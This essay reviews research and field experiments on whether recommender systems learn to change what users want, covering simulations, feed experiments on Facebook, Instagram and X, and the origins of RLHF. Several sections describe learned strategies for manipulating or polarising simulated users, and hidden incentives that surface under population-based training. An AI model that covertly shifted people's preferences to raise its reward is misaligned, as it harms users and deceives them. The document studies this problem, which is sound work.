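4. The system has enough data and flexibility to find a strategy that exploits this.

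If any of them is false, the system won't learn a strategy of changing people, though it might still change them by accident.

A system that maximises clicks gains from changing its users only if the change makes them click more. Making them more predictable is not enough by itself, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks.

### Ten rounds

Suppose an app makes ten recommendations to Ruth and can show her item A or item B each time. She always clicks on A with probability 0.5. She clicks on B with probability 0.3 the first three times she sees it, and with probability 0.8 after that. The expected numbers of clicks are

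always A: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0

always B: (3 × 0.3) + (7 × 0.8) = 6.5

A myopic system that knows the current probabilities compares 0.5 with 0.3 in every round, so it always shows A. A system that maximises total clicks shows B from the start. It loses 0.2 clicks in each of the first three rounds, gains 0.3 in each later round, and breaks even after round five. In a four-round session, it would also show A.

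Reinforcement learning often discounts later clicks by a factor γ per round. If the session never ends, B is better when

0.3(1 − γ³) + 0.8γ³ > 0.5

which means that γ has to be above about 0.74. A myopic system has a γ of zero.

A myopic system can still cause the change by accident. Many systems show a few random items to gather data. If Ruth happens to see B three times this way, her probability of clicking on it rises to 0.8, and the myopic system shows her B from then on.

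### Influence, preference shift and manipulation

Item B might be a history series with slow first episodes, or a series claiming that the moon landings were faked. Ruth's clicks could be identical in either case, but most people would welcome her learning to like the history series and object to her learning to like the other.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) says that a system influences a person if her preferences, beliefs or emotions would probably develop differently with it running than with a system that does nothing. This definition is very broad, since it counts a weather app as influencing a user when it tells her to expect rain.

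A preference shift is a change in what a user wants. Suppose a user named Ruth clicks on a history series more and more often. Her preferences may have shifted, or she may have learned what the series is like and found that it suits the tastes she already had. Click data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Manipulation is harder to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on one definition, but they describe four elements that a definition might include:

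- Incentive: changing people increases the reward that the system gets in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it had planned the change as a means to its objective.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

They think covertness is probably necessary. Influence that Ruth knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. Whether to require intent is less clear. A definition without it would cover a system that did something covert and harmful once, while trying out random recommendations. But including intent requires a test for whether a system is planning, and researchers don't agree on one.

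People also disagree about which changes are harmful. Some researchers avoid this disagreement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. By that standard, software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn would be manipulating them.

In the ten-round example, the far-sighted app has an incentive to show B, and it arguably has intent if it chose B to get the later clicks. Ruth probably doesn't know why B keeps appearing. Whether the app has manipulated her then depends mainly on whether showing her B harms her, which depends on what B is.

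### How a myopic learner can act for the long term

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that keeping a recommender myopic can fail to make the third premise false.

Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve if it makes better predictions, but also if its users become easier to predict, either because their interests change or because the less predictable ones leave. They call such a change in users auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs.

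In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden from a learner that would never learn the behaviour, however long it trained, and revealed to one that would learn it with enough training. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because it has too little data. In the ten-round example, the incentive to show B is present but hidden from the myopic system.

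To find out what reveals such incentives, they built a tiny test based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting in any round raises that round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time and get −0.5 a round, although it would get 0 a round if it always cooperated. Cooperating is like showing Ruth item B, because it lowers the reward now and raises it later.

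Simple myopic learners almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a model train in parallel. The software periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each one still trained only on its immediate reward. A learner that was cooperating had probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it scored well and the software copied it.

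Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the test even without this selection process. The researchers set it to ignore future rewards, yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. This happened because the learner usually repeats its last move, so it mostly receives a reward of 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects. The estimates for the two actions can end up almost equal, although defecting is always better in the current round.

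Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. When the site puts an article at the top of the page, the reader's interest in that topic grows, and the reader becomes more or less likely to return depending on how interesting they find the article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers also changed faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers built these reactions into the simulated readers, the experiment is evidence about training methods, not real readers.

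A remedy called context swapping repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner gets the benefit of any investment the first one makes. Context swapping nearly eliminated the problem in the small tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

Engineers retrain models, adjust settings and keep the versions that do best. In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest that this selection could favour long-term strategies even when each model optimises a short-term measure. Suppose Ruth's company tries fifty versions of its app for three months and keeps the one that brings the most users back. It might choose a version that succeeded by changing what people want, although nobody planned that and every model was myopic.

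### Polarising simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines recommenders that optimise for the long term. In the paper, "user tampering" means that a recommender manipulates people's opinions to increase later engagement.

They drew the possible causes of reward as a diagram. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's response and then to the reward, as the designers intend. Another runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to her responses to later recommendations, and then to the reward. Tampering is "learnable" if the second path exists and changing her opinions would increase the reward.

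A system "exploits" tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. This is a fairly concrete test of intent, although researchers can run it only on simulated people.

Designers can't easily remove the second path, because a recommender that uses reinforcement learning needs a record of past clicks, and people's opinions affect their clicks. Designers could instead build a separate model of Ruth's preferences and reward the system for the engagement this model predicts. But if Ruth became interested in politics on her own, an outdated model would keep treating her as uninterested.

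In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the system makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with click probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three sources, and a centrist starts with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. When left-wing or right-wing users see an article from the other side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. This rule draws on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

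A Q-learning system learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing articles for about the first quarter of the session, which revealed their political leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for another quarter, which lost clicks but made the users more left-wing. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists didn't become polarised, so it mostly showed them articles that matched their existing preferences. The system also used this strategy with four types of user that were absent from its training.

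As in the ten-round example, the system accepts fewer clicks early on to get more later. But a crude rule earned surprisingly similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten rounds, then sticking with whichever source had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept producing the polarising strategy even though another one did about as well. The result could also be reassuring, since it suggests a company would lose little by ruling out the polarising strategy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about a third of the crude rule's random articles came from the opposing side, so it polarised users a little too.

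The experiment also used a basic form of Q-learning because it is proven to converge on the best strategy, whereas companies use deep-learning versions that might not. The results therefore show which strategy works best if people react as assumed, but not whether a large commercial system would learn it.

### Estimating a shift before launch

Before releasing a new recommender, a company could try to predict how the system would change what its users want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this with ordinary logs.

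A model trained on the lists that users saw and the items they picked estimates a user's preferences at each step. Training adjusts the model until those preferences would explain the user's next choice. A new recommender is then tested on a simulated user. The recommender offers her a list, and the model predicts her choice, adds it to her history and estimates her new preferences. The process then repeats.

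The company still has to decide which changes in preferences are bad. Carroll and colleagues do this indirectly. They name a few "safe shifts", which they trust not to be very harmful, and flag recommenders that move users' preferences far from them. In one safe shift, the user keeps her initial preferences. In another, her preferences develop as they would if she saw random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

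To measure how far a recommender has shifted a user's preferences, researchers rescore the items she chose, once by her initial preferences and once by those she would have developed with random recommendations. If the items score well only by her current preferences, the recommender has probably changed what she wants.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. As in a model from economics, users drifted towards preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers also made people's choices less random around 80 and 270 degrees, so the recommender could earn more reward by moving their preferences there. This builds in Russell's assumption that some preferences make people more predictable.

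The table gives the total score of the chosen items by each set of preferences. The score by current preferences is the system's engagement.

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

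The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items people ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic system shifted people's preferences in the same direction, but by less.

The systems with a penalty trained on the sum of all three scores. This greatly improved both of the long-horizon system's safe-shift scores but reduced its engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss of about 30% slight, but it would be hard to persuade a company to accept it.

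Unsurprisingly, a system does better on the scores it trained on. More usefully, the penalty worked almost as well when the recommender trained on the model learned from logs instead of on the original simulated users. The learned model overestimated the total of the unpenalised recommender's three scores, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, but it still correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher.

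Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that not all real settings are like this. Which shifts count as safe is also debatable. Random recommendations might make some people more polarised, and penalising shifts away from Ruth's initial preferences would discourage a news feed from teaching her anything that changed her mind. Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with no incentive to change people over one with an incentive to keep them the same, because people should be free to respond to good arguments.

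### Which of a person's preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should optimise if it can affect the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one reward function. They use one for each state of mind a person might be in, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a man called Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the system stops showing it to him, he returns to his natural state. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Showing him conspiracy content adds −100 the first time and +100 each time after that, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist is the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps. They argue that recommenders using reinforcement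 learning have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

They also prove a more general version of the ten-round result for simple cases in which the system can permanently move a person from one state of mind to another. If the system can get a higher average reward after the change than it could without changing the person, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

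A longer horizon can also prevent harm. Suppose the app in the ten-round example could show a misleading headline that Ruth clicks on with probability 0.6, after which she trusts the app less and clicks on everything with probability 0.4. A myopic system starts with the headline and gets an expected 0.6 + (9 × 0.4) = 4.2 clicks. A far-sighted system avoids the headline because it accounts for the clicks that would be lost later. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

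If changing the horizon isn't a complete solution, designers could have the system judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. This would protect him if he started in his natural state, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, even if he began to lose interest. This approach could also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

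Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them.

| What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction by the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by her final preferences | Ignores any objections she had before the system changed her |
| Satisfaction by her initial preferences | Can lock her in, or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
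| Satisfaction by the preferences she would have had without the system | Rules out helping her improve on those preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on her preferences allowed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Her next response only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Requires somebody to choose that set |
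| Improvements that she would accept in every state of mind she could reach | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

The last objective comes closest to a guarantee, because no version of the person ends up worse off than she would be without the system. But Bob's two selves disagree completely about conspiracy content, so the system can't show him any. The same rule would prevent it from changing Ruth's tastes in a way she objects to now but would be grateful for later.

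### Testing the premises on real recommenders

The first premise has some support. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. Russell's argument also requires these changes to last long enough to affect later clicks, which needs to be tested with field evidence.

The second premise is plausible in general. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones. Russell's version requires that extreme political views in particular make people more profitable. The simulations can't test this, because the researchers decided in advance which preferences would be more profitable. YouTube claims that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, which, if correct, would be some evidence against Russell's version.

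Most deployed recommenders in 2022 were still myopic, so the third premise did not hold for them. Kasirzadeh and Evans reported in 2023 that platforms such as Facebook had started to integrate reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues wrote the same year that YouTube, Meta and others seemed to be considering a switch to more powerful systems that optimise long-term measures. The clickbait example suggests that such a switch could remove some short-term manipulation but make slower manipulative strategies possible.

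The fourth premise is the weakest. The simulated recommenders chose among three sources or six kinds of list, over sessions of 10 or 30 steps. Ruth's app chooses from billions of videos and would have to link a click in spring to a video it showed her the previous autumn. Any effect that one video has on her clicks by changing her politics is probably tiny compared with their ordinary variation. The app can also get clicks much more easily by finding more of what she already likes.

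However, a recommender could change what Ruth wants without understanding her mind. If people tend to watch more in the weeks after seeing a certain kind of video, a long-horizon system with millions of users could learn to show that kind of video more often. The videos might have changed people's preferences, formed a habit or introduced them to a channel they would have liked anyway, and the system wouldn't have to distinguish between these causes.

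Real recommenders may already have learned a simpler form of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think the spread of angry posts and clickbait is consistent with systems having learned which features attract an immediate response, though they say other causes, such as supply and demand, probably played a part. A system can attract such responses just by exploiting how people already react, so the spread of these posts is weak evidence that recommenders change what people want.

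Outsiders have trouble checking whether a recommender changes what its users want. Companies keep their recommenders secret, partly so that people can't game them, and a company that found evidence that its recommender manipulated users would damage its reputation by publishing it. When Twitter released parts of its algorithm in 2023, it left out the model's weights, the learned numbers that an auditor would need most. Without access to the systems, researchers have to look for changes in users.

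## Have deployed recommenders changed what people want?

In 2021 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff asked for evidence that recommenders were already doing what Russell described, changing users' preferences to make their clicks more predictable. He accepted that a sophisticated enough system could do this. But he thought it would be hard to make a real person more predictable, and that any gain from doing so would be much smaller than both the noise and the benefit of showing people what they already like.

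Freitas-Groff also distinguished between changing what people want and telling them that something exists. If an app introduces Ruth to a channel about canals, she may click on the channel's later videos, so the app benefits even if her tastes don't change. One person replied that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. Such a system might have an incentive to change people, but the reply included no evidence that it had changed anyone.

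### What a convincing test needs

If Ruth watches two tool clips a week in January and twenty a week in June, the app may have given her a taste for tools or found one she already had, or she may have bought a workbench. Researchers can account for outside causes like the workbench by randomly assigning people to different rankings. With enough people, about as many will buy workbenches in each group, so a difference in what the groups want by June probably comes from the ranking.

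The experiment also has to last long enough for preferences to change, and the researchers have to check later whether the change persisted, because the hostility someone feels just after reading an angry post may fade within days.

The hardest requirement is to measure preference by something other than engagement with the feed. People who see more tool clips will click on more of them, whether or not they have come to like them more. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) found that moving a post from second place to first on Reddit's largest politics forum raised the number of comments it received by 43.6%. Moehring then modelled a ranking designed to maximise each user's comments. In the model, users who favoured credible publishers continued to comment on those publishers' articles, while users who favoured less credible publishers saw and commented on even more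 of theirs. The two groups' behaviour grew further apart, although the model kept everyone's preferences fixed.

A better measure would be what each group chooses when both are offered the same items after the experiment. Researchers could also tell the comparison group about any channels the other group had discovered, to separate new tastes from new information.

The large field experiments have mostly measured political attitudes instead. A common outcome is affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the opposing one. Researchers ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees on a "feeling thermometer" and take the difference. The result is relevant to Russell's claim that recommenders make people more extreme, but it doesn't measure what anyone wants to watch.

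Small effects also require very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

16 / d²

people in each group. For a difference of 0.2 that is 400 people, but for 0.03 it is nearly 18,000. Asking everyone the same questions before the experiment lowers the number, because researchers can then allow for how people differed at the start.

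### Audits of YouTube

In 2018 the New York Times published an opinion piece called "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer". Academics have since audited YouTube's recommendations many times, including in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022). Some auditors use simulated users, which are accounts run by software that watches a chosen set of videos and records what YouTube recommends next. Others study the browsing histories of real people.

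The results conflict. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit that found a filter bubble, in which people mostly got recommendations that matched their existing views. The effect was strongest for right-leaning users. But Ledwich and Zaitsev examined recommendations among 800 political channels and found that the algorithm favoured mainstream media and politically neutral content over radical channels. Another audit found that YouTube favoured popular and mainstream videos, and that sad or negative videos tended to lead to happier ones.

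These findings could all be right. A recommender might send most people towards mainstream channels and still show a minority more and more of what they already agree with. YouTube also began demoting borderline videos in 2019, so audits from before and after that change examined different systems.

But neither kind of audit can show that YouTube changed what people want. A simulated user has no preferences to change. Browsing histories come from real people, but nobody assigned their recommendations at random. If a man watches more extreme videos in June than he did in January, he may have followed YouTube's suggestions, or he may have changed his mind for some other reason and gone looking for the videos.

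Experiments that alter video recommendations avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found that short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations from YouTube had only limited effects on polarisation. Stray and colleagues count the study among those that use simulated platforms, and warn that such results may not hold on real ones.

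### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on real feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics designed them with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not block publication of the results. *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, describes two of the experiments. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a third. All three experiments lasted about three months.

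| Change to the feed | Participants | What people saw | What happened to their attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources | No change in polarisation; less knowledge of the news |
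| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of content, compared with 53.7% in the control group | No measurable change on eight measures, including affective polarisation |

The chronological feed cut the time people spent on both platforms and had mixed effects on the quality of what they saw. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that untrustworthy content rose, because Meta's algorithm had been demoting sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, while hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half.

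In the experiment with like-minded sources, Facebook demoted all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a participant's politics, including those about holidays and pets. It mostly replaced them with posts from sources that leaned neither way, and the share from political opponents rose only modestly. Participants engaged with fewer like-minded posts in total but were more likely to engage with each one they saw. If the old feed had created their taste for such posts, seeing fewer of them might have weakened that taste over three months. The higher rate suggests that it didn't, but only weakly, because the like-minded posts that still reached people may have been the most appealing ones.

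### Why a null result may not settle the question

Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of their eight measures. The Facebook experiments had a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations on affective polarisation. They could have missed a smaller effect, which might still matter if it affected tens of millions of people or accumulated over the years.

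Nyhan and colleagues surveyed participants' attitudes between six and thirteen weeks after changing their Facebook feeds. Many participants had presumably used Facebook for years before the change. If a feed takes years to form someone's opinions, a few weeks of a different feed may not undo them.

In 2020 Facebook had also stopped counting angry reactions and given less weight to chains of reshares on political posts, so the control group saw a milder feed than users had seen in 2018, and the experiments can't show what the 2018 feed did to people.

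A participant's new feed also still consisted of posts that other people had written for the old algorithm. Milli and colleagues, who audited Twitter's feed, point out that the Facebook and Instagram experiments could not capture how rankings affect what people choose to post. Changing the feeds of some of the 23,000 Americans in a study would have given the Polish party that estimated its posts had become 80% negative no reason to change its tone. Even an American party would have had too few readers in the experiment to have a reason to change.

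These objections explain how an experiment could miss a large effect on society, but they are not evidence of one. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so it was rising long before news feeds existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

### Switching X's algorithm on

The Facebook and Instagram experiments took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of giving the algorithm to people who weren't using it. The researchers recruited American users of X in summer 2023. About a quarter of the sample used the chronological feed, and the rest used the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and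 4,965 people completed the final survey.

The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
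| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Only the three positive effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. As an example of the shift in opinion, 25% of people who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by looking at whom people followed. They found that X's algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. Some people who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 60% higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off doesn't unfollow anyone, so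 people may keep seeing posts from accounts it led them to follow. This could partly explain why the chronological feed had no political effect on Facebook and Instagram.

Of the outcomes in these experiments, the accounts people follow come closest to measuring what they want to see, because following someone is a deliberate choice that lasts beyond the current session. But Freitas-Groff's distinction applies here too. A conservative who discovers an activist she agrees with has gained information, and her tastes may be the same as before. The change in people's opinions about Trump and the war in Ukraine suggests that discovery isn't the whole explanation.

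The evidence for this asymmetry has limits. Participants had chosen their original feeds, so those whose algorithm was switched on may have differed from those whose algorithm was switched off. The result held after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. The chronological group was also fairly small, at about 1,200 people, and the researchers had lists of followed accounts for fewer than half of them. Because the algorithmic feed was X's default, many in this group had presumably used it before and chosen to leave, so the experiment is an imperfect test of first exposure.

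### Re-ranking the feed

A third group of experiments keeps the platform's algorithm but rearranges its results. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *Science*, 2025), participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed. A language model identified posts expressing hostility towards political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. These made up about a tenth of the posts people saw.

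The study had 1,256 participants and ran for ten days in summer 2024. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved the hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their usual feeds. The next day, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79).

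Extra hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder, and removing hostile posts had the opposite effect, according to answers to questions in the feed. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. The change in how people felt about their opponents may also have faded later, but Piccardi and colleagues didn't follow participants long enough to find out. Still, the experiment shows that a week of different posts can affect feelings about opponents, at least briefly. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

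Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people. Their extension changed the feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, using one of five rankings meant to benefit society. One ranking promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added posts from credible news sources across the political spectrum. A third promoted constructive posts without demoting any, a fourth showed posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and the fifth replaced political posts with ones that both Democrats and Republicans were likely to value.

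Together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of that, the gap between people's feelings for the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The gap has grown nationally by 0.6 degrees a year, so this would reverse about two and a half years of growth. People felt a little warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

This effect is very small, close to the limit of what the Facebook experiments could have detected. It was also found on one of ten main outcomes that the researchers specified in advance, and testing ten outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. All five rankings had effects in the same direction, which is encouraging, but the researchers compared them all with the same control group, so an unusually polarised control group would have made every ranking appear to reduce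 polarisation.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially if their feed had extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

Stray and colleagues think the effect on polarisation would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also gave writers and politicians no reason to post differently. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test them.

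### Where Russell's claim stands

Russell's argument starts from the premise that showing people items changes them, and the experiments on X support this for political feelings and opinions. The experiments provide much less evidence about preferences for content, which the theory is about. Only the data on followed accounts comes close to measuring these preferences, and it covers one platform in one summer.

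The experiments give little support to his claim that recommenders make people more politically extreme. Researchers have compared the algorithms of Facebook, Instagram and X with chronological feeds and found no effect on affective polarisation. The shift in opinions on X came mainly from Republicans and independents, so some conservatives may have become more conservative. But Democrats' opinions barely changed, and if the algorithm made people more extreme because extreme users are more predictable, it should have pushed Democrats to the left.

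None of these experiments tested whether the people who changed became more predictable, or whether they clicked more because they had changed. Stray and colleagues' results on time spent come closest to evidence. Their rankings made people slightly less polarised across the three platforms combined, but active time rose on X and fell on Facebook and Reddit, so the results don't consistently suggest that less polarised people use social media less. The posts themselves could also explain the changes in time, regardless of any change in the people reading them.

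The experiments also don't show that any recommender has learned to change its users. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one, as one would expect from a system that predicts immediate reactions. If conservative activists write posts that get strong reactions, a completely myopic system would promote those posts, and some readers would become more conservative as a by-product. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects may depend on what a platform's owner wants. Either would be a reason to worry about feeds, but neither requires a system that plans to change people.

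No experiment on a few thousand people's feeds could confirm or refute Russell's claims about the resurgence of fascism and the possible end of the European Union.

A direct test of his mechanism would randomly assign people to a myopic recommender or a long-horizon one, then check after some months whether the second group wanted different things and clicked more as a result. Outsiders could now attempt this with browser extensions, without a platform's permission. But they would be giving people a system to see whether it manipulated them. To minimise ethical concerns, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts rather than adding more. Piccardi and colleagues did add hostile posts to people's feeds, but only for a week.

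## Why did preference learning ask people to compare outputs instead of watching their behaviour?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips by watching pairs of short video clips of it moving and picking the clip they preferred. They didn't write a formula for a backflip or demonstrate one. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

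Chatbot developers later used this method, which became known as RLHF. It relies on nearly the same mathematics as a recommender, but it learns from judgments that people make on request. In their papers, safety researchers mostly explain the decision to ask people with reasons other than what clicks did to news feeds.

### Two losses side by side

A team at OpenAI used comparisons to train a language model to summarise posts from the forum Reddit, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues describe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The team hired people, known as labellers, to read a post and two summaries of it and choose the better summary. The reward model gives every summary a score r, and its training minimises

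−ln σ(r(post, chosen summary) − r(post, rejected summary))

averaged over all the comparisons. Leaving out its penalty on large parameters, BPR minimises

−ln σ(s(user, clicked item) − s(user, unclicked item))

BPR's loss and the reward model's loss are both the negative logarithm of the logistic function of a difference between two scores. If the reward model scored the chosen summary 0.4 and the rejected one 0.9, its loss would be the same as BPR's for Ruth's documentary and the bread ovens. Because the loss depends only on the difference, the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one after training by shifting the scores so that the summaries written by Reddit users averaged zero.

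BPR's score depends on the user, though, so it can put the documentary first for Ruth and last for her neighbour. The reward model's score depends on the post and the summary but not on the labeller. Suppose three of four labellers prefer summary A to summary B. The loss is lowest when A's score is higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.1, because σ(ln 3) is 0.75. The fourth labeller's opinion makes this gap smaller, but the model can't learn that this labeller has different tastes and would be happier with B.

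The formula is much older than either use of it. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way to estimate scores from paired comparisons. If two items have scores a and b, the probability that the first one wins is

e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))) = σ(a − b)

Christiano and colleagues follow the Bradley-Terry model. They compare it to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. In their version, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for each moment.

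"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also allows for human error, which BPR does not. It assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the probability of a choice becomes 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05. Suppose the model scores one clip 10 points above another and a careless judge picks the lower-scoring one. The allowance reduces the loss on that answer from about 10 to about 3, so one mistake has less influence on the model.

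*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four outputs instead of the better of two, because reading the prompt takes time and a labeller who has read it may as well judge more options. It trained its reward model with a softmax loss, the main alternative to BPR in recommenders.

A shared formula doesn't show that one field took it from the other, since both could have got it from statistics. The papers' citations are better evidence.

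### What the researchers cited

Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. They also mention projects that used people's preferences for other purposes, such as designing animations. They don't include recommender systems in their discussion of related work.

One of the ten papers, *APRIL* (2012), provides an indirect link. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train robots that work in swarms. A designer may know what the swarm should do but not what reward each robot should get. In their method, a robot performs, an expert judges whether the performance is better than the best one so far, and the algorithm updates its estimate of what the expert likes.

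To make that estimate, Akrour and colleagues solved the same problem that Joachims had set for clicks in 2002, using a version of his Ranking SVM. To decide what to show the expert next, they adapted Viappiani and Boutilier's research on online recommendation. In that research, a user sees a few items and selects the one she prefers. The recommender chooses the items both to learn her tastes and to offer her something good. It learns from deliberate choices, unlike the app that logged Ruth's evening.

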